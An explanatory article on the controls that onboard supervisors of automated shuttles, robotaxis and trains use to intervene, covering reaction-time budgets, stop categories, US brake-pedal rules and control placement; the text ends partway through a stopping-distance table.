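# Intervention controls for onboard supervisors of automated vehicles and trains

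## The onboard supervisor and the task of intervening

An onboard supervisor is a person who rides in an automated vehicle or train and whose job includes watching it and intervening when something goes wrong. Companies use many titles for the job, including attendant, safety operator, safety driver, safety monitor and train captain. For most of a shift, the automation does the driving. In a road vehicle, this is an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drives the vehicle without continuous human control. On a train, it is automatic train operation (ATO), which accelerates and brakes the train and stops it at platforms. The supervisor intervenes through intervention controls, which are the buttons, pedals, levers, touchscreen icons and handheld controllers that change what the automation is doing.

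Whether an intervention works depends partly on the supervisor's skill and alertness. It also depends on earlier decisions by designers and operating companies about what the controls can do, where they are placed, how they are labeled, what the procedures require and how much the automation helps the supervisor spot problems.

### Forms of the job

Low-speed shuttles probably give their supervisors the most to do. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-week pilot in Detroit, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, that linked two residential communities with a medical centre. The shuttle followed a fixed route at no more than 18 km/h. At some intersections it stopped and could not tell when to restart, so the operator decided when and pressed a software button. It could not steer round parked cars, and it sometimes braked hard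 for steam rising from manholes, so the operator drove past these obstacles with a controller. Before switching back, the operator had to bring the shuttle within three metres of its route and ten degrees of the right heading, or it might brake sharply or swerve. Some shuttles have no steering wheel. Operators quoted in Darwin CAV's *What's it like to operate an autonomous passenger vehicle?* had to learn to use a handheld controller and an emergency stop, which overrides other functions, halts the vehicle and keeps it halted until someone resets it.

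A safety driver sits behind an ordinary steering wheel and pedals, usually in a prototype. The industry's guidance, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), says this person must anticipate failures and control the vehicle during them. For early testing, it recommends a second person aboard so that the safety driver can concentrate on safety while all the systems are still monitored.

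Tesla employees rode as safety monitors in the front passenger seat when the company opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. According to Electrek, they had buttons to stop the car or make it pull over. They could not drive from that seat, and Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* described a ride on which the monitor had to get out in the middle of the road, walk round to the driver's seat and finish a left turn by hand. Tesla later put its monitors behind the wheel as the service spread to highways. Electrek's *Tesla moves 'Robotaxi' safety monitor from passenger to driver's seat* suggested that the change might have had more to do with regulation.

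The job is older and more settled on trains. According to Railway News' *What is Automatic Train Operation*, the operator of a semi-automatic train, such as those on London's Victoria and Jubilee lines, sits in a cab, starts each departure, works the doors and deals with emergencies, while the system handles speed, braking and the precise stop at the platform. London's Docklands Light Railway doesn't need anyone in a cab, and staff work among the passengers and close the doors from there. RTSC's *Research* on unattended metros found that some metro operators keep attendants on trains that can run with nobody aboard, for customer service among other reasons. RTSC calls these lines "Attended GoA4", but their staff are onboard supervisors only if the company has also given them something to monitor and a way to intervene.

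Robotaxi companies are now removing the onboard supervisor. In August 2026 a crowdsourced tracker logged 170 Tesla rides in Austin over two weeks, none with a monitor aboard, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. The article added that the tracker's creator had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. The following month Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*. In November Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Lucid and Uber, took the safety driver out of its test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026). Automated shuttles, however, still need a person aboard, both to satisfy regulators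 and to assure safety, according to *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (2025), a study of eight operators.

### Who must act when the automation fails

A passenger may also have an emergency button or an intercom, but has neither the supervisor's training nor the duty to watch.

A conventional bus driver who sees something unexpected moves or stops the bus. According to Darwin CAV, the operator of an automated shuttle must first anticipate how the shuttle will react and then judge whether that reaction needs correcting. If the operator acts at once, they may override automation that would have coped, perhaps throwing a standing passenger off balance unnecessarily. If they wait to see what the automation does, they lose time in which an intervention could still help.

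A remote operator does related work from an office, over a data link. SAE International, the engineering standards body, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving in the 2021 revision of its terms, according to the trade magazine Assembly. Many services have both onboard and remote supervision. Control centre staff watch the service and can instruct the person aboard or command the vehicle, so a human may be supervising even when the driver's seat is empty.

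SAE's levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, are the usual way to divide responsibility on the road. Up to Level 2, the human is the driver and must notice a failure unprompted. At Level 3, the system drives, and a "fallback-ready user" must take over on request. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) gives the example of a car driving itself through freeway congestion when it meets emergency crews rerouting traffic to an exit. The system issues a request to intervene, and the person in the driver's seat becomes the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions* explains in plain language that at Level 4 someone may have to drive to reach the destination, but not to keep the trip safe. At Level 5, no one has to drive for either reason.

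The operating company's instructions to its staff are a better guide than a vehicle's automation level to whether somebody aboard has to act, because the levels describe what the design intends. In SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a "role" is what the design expects of the human or the system, not necessarily what either does. Read literally, the levels give the attendant on a Level 4 shuttle no safety function. But a prototype Level 4 system carries a safety driver because its makers intend it to handle its own failures and have not yet shown that it can. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium accordingly distinguishes its test driver, who must expect failures without waiting for a request to intervene, from the fallback-ready user of Level 3.

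The rail grades of automation are more helpful here because they allocate tasks one by one. The Office of Rail and Road, the British regulator, reproduces the allocation in its *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). At grade 2, technical systems secure the route, the speed and the separation between trains. Automatic train protection (ATP), a safety system separate from ATO, does part of this work by forcing the train to brake if it breaks a speed or separation limit. Staff are still responsible for avoiding people and obstacles on the track, so the operator of a grade 2 train has to keep looking out of the front window. At grade 3, the system also takes over avoiding people and obstacles. Staff still put the train into service, supervise its condition and handle emergencies, and on some lines they work the doors. At grade 4, technical systems do all of this, with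 control centre staff available for emergencies.

### Supervisory control and Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers called this kind of work supervisory control long before there were robotaxis. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, defined it as a situation in which a person uses a computer's help to interpret what is happening and sets subgoals that a computer then tries to achieve automatically. He gave the supervisor six functions: planning, teaching the machine by giving it commands, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. Intervening could mean dealing with an emergency, assuming manual control or reprogramming the machine.

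Most onboard supervisors do only part of that job. On the Detroit shuttle, other people mapped the route and programmed the stops before the service opened. The operator could still set a small subgoal by telling the shuttle to move off from an intersection, but the rest of the job was mostly monitoring, discovering failures and intervening. Unlike Sheridan's supervisor, who knows the plan from having made it, an attendant who had no part in the planning has to learn from training and displays what the vehicle is supposed to be doing.

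The best-known argument that such a job is badly designed is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and may have little support for doing them. Two tasks always remain, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

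Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire by controlling it and retrieve easily only if they use it often. It also requires a current picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build that picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly cannot prepare this way. Because a takeover generally happens when something is already wrong, the operator also needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Monitoring is difficult too, she argued, because people cannot keep watching for long when almost nothing happens. She concluded that, paradoxically, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

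Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and contains no experiment on vehicles, but its points about practice and skill also apply to onboard supervisors. Operators in the Detroit pilot intervened often because the shuttle needed so much help. With that practice, they came to recognise the patterns in its failures and began taking manual control before trouble developed. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium warns that as the technology improves, failures become rarer and test drivers must stay vigilant for longer stretches, which is also Bainbridge's point. She remarked, too, that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators. Similarly, a bus driver retrained as a shuttle attendant brings years of experience reading traffic, which a later recruit who has only ever supervised shuttles may lack.

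Time is the harder problem. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would do for failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, and that if nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Applied strictly to vehicles, that would rule out relying on an onboard supervisor for any sudden event. But vehicles have two advantages over the plants she wrote about. A person looking through the windscreen can often see trouble coming before the automation reacts to it, and a shuttle or a train, unlike an aircraft, can usually stop. Some events develop too quickly for the control centre to handle but slowly enough for an onboard supervisor to catch, provided the supervisor is well supported.

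### The chain of intervention

An intervention can be divided into six steps. The supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide to act, reach a control, and operate it. The vehicle must then respond. These steps are roughly a more detailed version of Sheridan's "discover" and "intervene". Each step has a corresponding design support.

| Link | What has to happen | Design support |
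|---|---|---|
| Notice | The supervisor's attention gets to the problem | Alerts, and displays close to the line of sight |
| Understand | The supervisor grasps what the vehicle is doing and which mode it is in | Clear indication of the automation's state and next move |
| Decide | The supervisor commits to an action | Procedures that state when to intervene, and authority to do so |
| Reach | A hand or foot gets to the control | Placement of controls and seat |
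| Operate | The supervisor picks the right control and works it correctly | Labels, coding and feedback |
| Vehicle responds | The vehicle does what the supervisor wants | The right set of actions, available in the current mode |

Mode here means the state that determines whether the human or the automation controls the vehicle, and what each control does. A supervisor who is wrong about the mode may press the correct button and get no response.

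Weak links are easy to find in practice. Zhong and colleagues reported that in Detroit, the screen showing satellite connection and sensor data hung above the operator's head, so operators had to look away from the road to read it. The operators also found the restart button awkward to use from where they sat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a minor shuttle collision in Las Vegas in 2017, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, lists among the contributing causes that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control.

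The chain is a simplification. An experienced operator with a thumb already on the stop button skips a link, and people sometimes brake first and understand afterwards. The chain is useful mainly because every link takes time, and together the links must fit between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment when an intervention can still change the outcome.

In a hypothetical case, a shuttle is travelling at 18 km/h, or 5 metres per second, towards a ladder that sticks out from a parked van at a height its sensors do not cover. The ladder comes into view 25 metres ahead. The brakes slow the shuttle by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 6.25 metres to stop. The brakes must therefore take hold within the first 18.75 metres, which gives a time budget of 3.75 seconds. The attendant is alert and well trained, and has a clear procedure to stop for any obstruction. Noticing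 the ladder takes 1 second, understanding the situation 0.6, deciding 0.4, reaching the panel 0.5 and pressing a button 0.3, and the brakes need another 0.2 to take hold. This takes 3 seconds in total, so the shuttle stops nearly 4 metres short of the ladder.

Now suppose that the panel has two identical, unlabelled red buttons, one for the emergency stop and one for silencing an alarm. The attendant presses the wrong one, waits to feel the brakes, then presses the other. This delays braking by 1.5 seconds, so the brakes take hold at 4.5 seconds, with 2.5 metres left, and the shuttle hits the ladder at about 14 km/h. The missing labels were enough to cause the collision, even though the attendant was alert and trained, the procedure was clear, the panel was well placed and the brakes were sound.

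An alert that drew the attendant's attention to the ladder one second sooner would have made up for the time lost to the mistake. Time saved at one step can offset a delay at another, but only if every step is possible. If the panel had had no stop button, even ten seconds of extra warning would not have helped the attendant press one.

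## Which actions the supervisor must be able to take

An onboard supervisor needs more than a stop button. One working button was all the attendant needed to avoid the ladder, but other situations call for different actions. A train's doors may close on a passenger's bag just before departure. A truck may reverse towards a shuttle that has already stopped. Smoke may fill the cabin, or a delivery van may block the route for an hour.

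The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machines that move by themselves, such as driverless tractors, comes close to providing an official list of actions. According to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary for makers of farm equipment, such a machine can have a supervisor who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The machine must send the supervisor information and alerts. A tractor has no passengers or timetable, so the onboard supervisor of a vehicle or train needs to be able to do more.

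| Action | What the vehicle does | A typical need |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Halts, ignores other commands and stays halted until someone resets it | A child runs in front of the shuttle |
| Controlled stop in lane | Brakes moderately in its own path while the automation still steers | The road ahead looks blocked, but not yet close |
| Pulling over | Drives on to a place outside moving traffic and stops there | A passenger feels ill on a busy road |
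| Holding at a station | Stays put after its departure time | A door has closed on a bag strap |
| Warning others | Sounds a horn, flashes its lamps or carries an announcement | A truck is reversing towards the vehicle |
| Operating doors | Opens its doors, or keeps them shut | Smoke in the cabin, or fast traffic beside the door |
| Moving the vehicle | Travels under human control, usually slowly | The vehicle has come to rest across a junction |
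| Resuming service | Returns to automated driving | The obstruction has gone |

Some similar actions cannot replace each other. For example, a supervisor who can stop a moving train still needs a control that holds it at the platform. If a train accelerates at 1 metre per second every second and the supervisor applies the brakes after three seconds, it travels 4.5 metres before braking and, if it brakes at the same rate, another 4.5 metres before stopping. It would drag a trapped passenger nine metres, whereas a hold control would prevent it from leaving.

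The supervisor should arguably also be able to slow the vehicle down. Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives slowing down as an example of a short command that changes what an automated process does without ending it. Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they take. Pausing the process until the situation changes takes the least. Taking over detailed control and temporarily altering the system's data, thresholds or rules take more. The higher levels, which involve experiments, delayed effects and several interacting processes, matter less to somebody watching a single vehicle. Herrmann derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments. A shuttle that slows from 18 to 9 km/h needs a quarter of the distance to stop, about 1.6 metres instead of 6.25,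 and its passengers may hardly notice the change in speed.

The robotaxi industry also uses the term "emergency stop" for a passenger's button, which works differently from a supervisor's emergency stop. In the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), when a passenger presses the button, the vehicle first looks for an immediately available place to stop outside active traffic. If it finds none, it makes a controlled stop in its own path. It may then switch on its hazard lamps and wait for the fleet operator to authorise it to move. According to WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles*, the industry distinguishes this button from an emergency call, which connects the passenger to fleet staff who can reroute the vehicle or have it pull over.

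That design suits a passenger who has noticed a fire or a threatening stranger. But if someone has just stepped in front of the vehicle, searching for a better stopping place would waste the time available to brake, so the supervisor needs a separate command to stop immediately.

### What a stop does to power and brakes

Makers of industrial machines have had to define stopping more exactly. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power feeding the actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement).

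A category 0 stop, which the standard terms an uncontrolled stop, removes that power immediately, as Schneider Electric explains. According to Eaton, the motor shuts down and the machine either comes to rest by itself or slows mechanically. The term does not indicate whether mechanical or hydraulic brakes come on, according to a note to the definition reproduced in *Stop Categories*.

Cutting a vehicle's power is useful only if the loss of power also applies the brakes. With its motor off, a shuttle travelling at 18 km/h on level ground would coast for about 125 metres if only rolling resistance slowed it, at roughly 0.1 m/s². On a downhill slope steeper than about one percent, it would not stop. One way to make a power loss apply the brakes is to use springs that push them on unless power holds them off. Train brakes have long worked on a similar principle, applying when the brake pipe loses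 air pressure.

A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has stopped, then removes it. On a vehicle, this lets the motor help with braking and the automation keep steering, which matters on a bend. Once the power is off, a mechanical brake has to hold the vehicle. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under power but leaves the power on afterwards, so the vehicle can move off again without a restart. It suits a hold at a station or a brief pause in traffic.

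ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, permits only stop categories 0 and 1. iTeh's *Safety of machinery* summarises the 2006 edition, which a 2015 edition has replaced. The stop command must stay in force until someone resets it by hand at the place where it was triggered, and the reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. This protects anyone who has climbed down to look under the wheels, but if a passenger presses a button at the far end of a train, the supervisor must go there to reset it before the train can move.

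Both standards cover machinery, and cars and trains have their own rules. But a buyer of shuttles can use the categories to ask precisely what any stop control does to the power and the brakes.

### Whether a stop control is enough

Whether a stop control alone is enough for the supervisor depends mostly on the vehicle's speed and where it would come to rest. These two factors largely determine whether the vehicle can stop quickly, whether it is safe once stationary, whether anyone can press the button in time, and whether other staff can deal with recovery later.

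How quickly a vehicle or train can stop is easy to check, because its stopping distance equals its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate. The figures below exclude the supervisor's reaction time.

| Vehicle | Speed | Braking rate (m/s²) | Time to stop | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 18 km/h | 2 | 2.5 s | 6 m |
| Train | 80 km/h | 1 | 22 s | 247 m |
| Car, braking moderately | 100 km/h | 2 | 14 s | 193 m |
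| Car, braking hard | 100 km/h | 7 | 4 s | 55 m |

So the claim holds for a slow shuttle, but it often fails for a train. By the time the operator sees a person on the track, the train may be too close to stop, and sounding the horn may do more good than braking. A car on a highway can stop fairly quickly, but only by braking hard, which can hurt the people inside.

Evidence of that harm came out in 2026, when TechCrunch reviewed injury data that robotaxi employers had given to the US workplace safety regulator. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) counts at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in three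 cities in 2025, most of them from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained braking event. Richman describes a driver who missed 175 days of work after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path.

In these cases the automation braked without a supervisor pressing a stop control, so the reports don't show how often people are hurt when a supervisor intervenes. They don't give an overall injury rate either. Both companies responded that the injuries came from fleets that had driven millions of miles, or tens of millions in Waymo's case, and Zoox added that hard braking is sometimes necessary. That is fair, since the car that braked for the children may well have done the right thing even though it injured its driver.

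The reports do establish that braking can injure a person sitting in a car whose job is to watch the road. Passengers standing in a shuttle or train have less to hold them in place and are probably looking at their phones. Zoox drivers also described "nogo" events, the company's term for when an internal fault shuts down the driving system completely and the car stops abruptly, sometimes at high speed. If a supervisor's only control produced a stop like that, they would have to risk hurting passengers every time something looked slightly wrong. Providing a moderate stop for doubtful cases and a hard stop for certain danger would avoid this.

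A stationary vehicle won't run anybody over, but other vehicles can still hit it. In the 2017 Las Vegas collision, a truck kept reversing and hit a shuttle that had already stopped. For this reason, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium prefers a stopping place outside the traffic and suggests warning passengers that vehicles may be passing close by. Its examples of emergencies also show that stopping is not always enough. Stopping solves the problem if a bridge ahead has collapsed, but if the cabin is on fire, people also need open doors. If one passenger is attacking another, stopping on an empty road may only delay help. A train with a fire aboard is usually better off reaching the next station than stopping in a tunnel.

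Herrmann distinguishes an intervention, which is temporary and leaves the system active in the background, from an emergency stop, which shuts the system down and requires a restart that may be slow and awkward. He argues that people tend to avoid emergency stops for this reason, and instead let the process run or find workarounds. For example, some truck drivers whose automatic braking reacts to cars merging just in front of them switch it off near highway entrances, then forget to switch it on again. He proposes a button that suspends the braking function for a set time.

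A rough calculation shows how a slow restart could delay a supervisor's decision to press the emergency stop. Suppose the supervisor treats a collision as being as bad as 500 minutes of lost service. If an emergency stop loses 10 minutes and a gentle stop that the supervisor can release at once loses 30 seconds, the emergency stop is worth pressing once the chance of a collision passes 2 percent, and the gentle stop once it passes 0.1 percent. If the apparent chance doubles every half second as the vehicle closes on an obstacle, it takes a little over two seconds to rise from 0.1 to 2 percent. By comparison, the shuttle that met the ladder had a time budget of 3.75 seconds.

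Supervisors do not make this calculation in the driver's seat, and Herrmann offers no data on how strong the effect is. A supervisor who sees a child in the road is unlikely to think about the timetable. Reluctance to intervene probably matters more when the problem is ambiguous, which is when acting early would help most. The Detroit operators, who could hand control back afterwards, intervened readily, but they had little choice with that shuttle.

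Herrmann's proposed intervention button can hand control back automatically after a preset time, a feature that doesn't transfer well to vehicles. The supervisor should decide when a pause ends, because a shuttle that moved off unprompted after thirty seconds could run over the attendant who had got out to look underneath.

To discourage passengers from misusing their stop button, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggests warning labels, awkward placement or a control that takes two separate motions. All of these would also slow down a supervisor who had to use the same button, which is a good reason to give the supervisor a separate one.

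Finally, the supervisor must be able to move a vehicle that has stopped. A shuttle halted in a car park can wait an hour for a technician, but one on a level crossing may need to be moved in under a minute, and one at a busy junction blocks buses and fire engines until someone moves it. The control centre can sometimes do this over the data link, but not if the vehicle stopped because the link was lost. Otherwise, only the supervisor is close enough, so they need a way to drive the vehicle and then return it to automation.

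### The case for fewer functions

The supervisor has to learn every added function and keep practising it because, as Bainbridge argued, skills that people rarely use fade. More controls on a panel also mean more chances to press the wrong one, as the attendant with two red buttons did. Manual driving has the most serious drawback, because a supervisor who takes the wheel can cause a crash that the automation would have avoided. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, similarly argues that in vehicles that carry only passengers, somebody could press a brake pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the driving system.

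This reply is a good argument against a crowded panel but a weaker one against the list of actions, because an action may still be needed after its control is removed. If the attendant cannot move the shuttle, someone else must, and that person also needs training, as well as a working data link or a ride to the scene.

The actions also differ in how fast they must happen. An emergency stop, a hold and a horn must work within a second or two, and the doors must work nearly as fast in a fire. Pulling over can take half a minute. Moving the vehicle and resuming service usually happen after it has stopped, when the supervisor has time to read a screen, open a locked compartment or call the control centre for permission. So a designer can keep two or three controls within immediate reach and make the rest slower to use, perhaps available only at a standstill. This keeps most of the protection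 against error and still lets the supervisor do what the situation demands.

The supervisor of a slow shuttle on a private campus probably needs only to be able to stop the vehicle, hold it in place, sound the horn and operate the doors, provided that a control centre answers promptly and can move the vehicle. The case for letting the supervisor drive manually is stronger when the vehicle is faster, in heavier traffic or farther from help.

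When a panel lacks the action people want, they are likely to improvise with the controls it has. Herrmann's workarounds are one example, and Tesla's first robotaxis may have led to another.

### Tesla's passenger-seat monitors

Tesla's monitors in Austin had a touchscreen stop button marked "Stop in Lane". Observers of the early rides also reported that monitors kept a hand at the button that opens the door, apparently so that they could use it to halt the car. If so, the choice is understandable, because a monitor can keep a finger resting on a physical button, which isn't practical with a touchscreen icon. But the button then had two functions, and a monitor who wanted to stop the car might not have wanted to open the door.

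Of the listed actions, the arrangement covered stopping, pulling over and doors, but the monitor could move the vehicle only after changing seats. At city speeds this mostly affects recovery, because the car has already stopped and the danger comes from traffic around it. On a highway it would be much worse. A car that stops in its lane there becomes an obstacle to vehicles approaching at 100 km/h, and sometimes only steering will avoid a crash. This reasoning supports putting monitors behind the wheel for highway trips, as Tesla did from September 2025, though regulation may also have influenced that decision.

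Tesla now appears to run without monitors in Austin, according to the crowdsourced tracker. Its practice elsewhere is less clear. In *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, Condon (2026) reported that the network had expanded to five other cities in Texas and Florida but did not mention whether monitors ride there.

Without an onboard monitor, remote staff have to move a stuck car. According to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*, Tesla has told regulators that remote operators occasionally move its cars after a crash or to get around an obstacle. The company has also disclosed two low-speed crashes that happened while remote operators were in control. These crashes show that remote operation doesn't eliminate errors, but the risk is hard to judge because the number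 of remote moves is not public.

### What US law requires

In the United States, the argument over manual controls has focused on the brake pedal. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 135, which covers cars and light trucks, requires a foot control for the service brakes. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, can audit those certifications afterwards.

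In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand- and foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Vehicles with manual driving controls would still have to meet all existing requirements, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Stopping-distance limits would stay the same for all vehicles.

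Crowell's briefing describes a new test for vehicles without a brake pedal. Testers would measure stopping distance from the moment the driving system transmits its electronic braking command, rather than from the moment a foot applies force, as they do for cars with a pedal. The braking system would have to be on board, so a manufacturer could not rely entirely on commands sent from outside. The parking brake would still have to hold the vehicle mechanically for five minutes on a 20 percent slope. A vehicle also needs this kind of hold at the end of a category 1 stop.

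For onboard supervisors, the proposal's effect would depend on the type of vehicle. A safety driver in a converted production car would still have a pedal. An attendant in a purpose-built robotaxi would be in the same position as a passenger, and NHTSA wrote that it "is taking no position at this time" on how passengers should be able to tell such a vehicle to stop.

AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, quoted that sentence in its objection to the proposal. It wants NHTSA to settle how passenger stop controls and the onboard braking system will work together before letting manufacturers remove manual brakes. It also wants firefighters and police, who face the same recovery problem when they arrive after a stop, to be able to control these vehicles by hand, especially once the automation has stopped working.

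The existing brake standard applies until a final rule takes effect, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA's *Extension of comment period* gave the public 30 more days to respond to the proposal. In the meantime, manufacturers can ask for an exemption. At Zoox's request, NHTSA (2026) exempted the company's robotaxi from parts of eight standards, including the brake standard, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The exemption allows up to 5,000 vehicles over the two years, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*.

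In its decision to exempt the Zoox vehicle, NHTSA acknowledged that no federal performance requirements exist for automated driving systems, and that it has no authority to demand a higher level of safety from one when it considers an exemption. The exemption is therefore not a finding that the vehicle drives safely without a human. NHTSA did attach an oversight condition, under which it will issue operating authorisations that may expand as the technology matures.

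Tesla did not seek an exemption for the Cybercab, which also lacks a brake pedal. It certified that the car meets every applicable standard and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards do not apply to the car.

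*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests a week later, to be answered under oath. NHTSA asked how a car without a brake pedal satisfies the rule that calls for a foot control, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls in order to certify the car. Temporary controls could raise a separate problem, because manufacturers may not disable required safety equipment. Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline but marked the entire response confidential, so the public doesn't know which argument the company is making. The audit has not yet established whether a manufacturer can lawfully leave out the pedal without an exemption or a new rule.

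## Placing controls within reach

In the ladder example, the attendant reached the panel in half a second, which is realistic only if the panel is close and the attendant has a hand free. As a design requirement, reach is the time between deciding to act and starting to operate the control. It is measured from the posture the supervisor actually adopts, which is often worse than the one the designer pictured.

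Zhong and colleagues reported that the Detroit operators worked from a backup seat with no backrest, and that one swerve nearly threw an operator off it. *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations* (Fox and Martelaro, 2025) describes attendants who had to pivot frequently to see around the shuttle. Its display was at an awkward height, so they kept raising their arms to use it, which strained them and made them less accurate. For *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator*, Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl (2024) interviewed nine operators from three shuttle projects in and around Hamburg. The shuttles had no operator's seat, and the passenger seats did not face the screens and controls, so operators stood all shift and sometimes leaned over the seats to use a device. One complained of having to stretch to reach the turn-signal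 buttons.

A supervisor standing in a moving shuttle needs one hand to hold a rail. A two-handed control is therefore slow to use even when it is close, because the supervisor must first find another way to stay upright.

An operating company can run a simple trial to estimate how long attendants take to reach the stop button. Attendants ride a normal route, doing their usual work, and press the button whenever a lamp lights. They then repeat the trial with a finger already resting on the button. The difference between the two times is roughly the reach time. The slowest results matter more than the average, because attendants regularly have to turn away to help passengers, for example with a seatbelt.

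### Reach envelopes and Fitts's law

Car designers place controls using reach envelopes, three-dimensional surfaces that mark how far a seated person's hand can reach. ISO's *Passenger cars* (1996) tabulates envelopes for grasping a 25-millimetre knob with three fingers, covering driver populations with different proportions of men and women. SAE International's *Driver Hand Control Reach* (2022) gives boundaries that a chosen percentage of US drivers can reach in cars and light trucks. SAE first issued it in 1976 and reaffirmed it in November 2022.

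Both standards are about drivers. In ISO's definition, the person reaching has the other hand on the steering wheel and the right foot on the accelerator. A shuttle attendant may have neither a wheel nor an accelerator and is free to turn, lean and step, so their envelope moves around the cabin with them. The driver's envelope is also wrong for a supervisor in the passenger seat of an ordinary car, as Tesla's monitors were. Designers can still use the method by drawing an envelope for each place the supervisor sits or stands and putting the urgent controls where the envelopes overlap. If they don't overlap, the vehicle needs more than one set of controls, or a set that moves with the supervisor.

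An envelope only settles whether a hand can get to a control. To estimate how long the movement takes, designers can use Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954:

T = a + b log₂(2D / W)

T is the time the hand takes to move, D is the distance to the middle of the target, and W is the target's width along the line of movement. The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to measurements. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.1 seconds and b is 0.1 seconds per bit, the unit of the logarithm. For a button 4 centimetres wide and 32 centimetres away, 2D/W is 16, so the logarithm is 4 and the movement takes 0.5 seconds. Either doubling the distance or halving the width adds 0.1 seconds.

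*Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) tested a device similar to the handheld controllers on shuttles. In this laboratory study at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, twelve men each held a pendant, a portable controller for programming an industrial robot, and watched a robot arm repeat a task. When the arm moved erratically, each man took his hand off a touch pad and hit the emergency stop. The timer started when the hand left the pad, so the results exclude the time spent noticing the movement and deciding to act.

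Average times ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 seconds. Buttons on the front face were quickest, apparently because the hand had to change direction to hit a button on the side or top. A one-inch button was quicker than a half-inch one in all ten positions, but only by about a hundredth of a second on average. Fitts's law, with the illustrative constants, predicts a difference of a tenth of a second. The measured difference may have been smaller because the buttons stood well above the surface, and people can slap a raised button without aiming carefully.

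The test was easier than real work on a shuttle because the men were young, had practised twenty stops beforehand and knew that the robot would malfunction. Still, the results support the rule of thumb that once a control is within the supervisor's reach, its size and exact position change the reaching time by perhaps a tenth or two of a second. Having to fetch the control can add several seconds.

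### What a delay costs in distance

Adding the distance covered during the delay to the braking distance gives the total a vehicle needs in order to stop:

d = vt + v² / 2r

Here v is the speed, r is the braking rate, and t is the total delay from the first usable sign of trouble until the brakes take hold.

In this example, a shuttle travelling at 25 km/h (6.94 m/s) brakes at 3 m/s² on a straight, level, dry road. The automation neither slows the shuttle nor steers round the obstacle. The assumed total delay is 1.5 seconds if the supervisor is already holding the control, plus 6 seconds if they have to fetch it from a compartment.

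| | Control in hand | Control in a compartment |
|---|---|---|
| Total delay | 1.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Distance before the brakes take hold | 10.4 m | 52.1 m |
| Braking distance | 8.0 m | 8.0 m |
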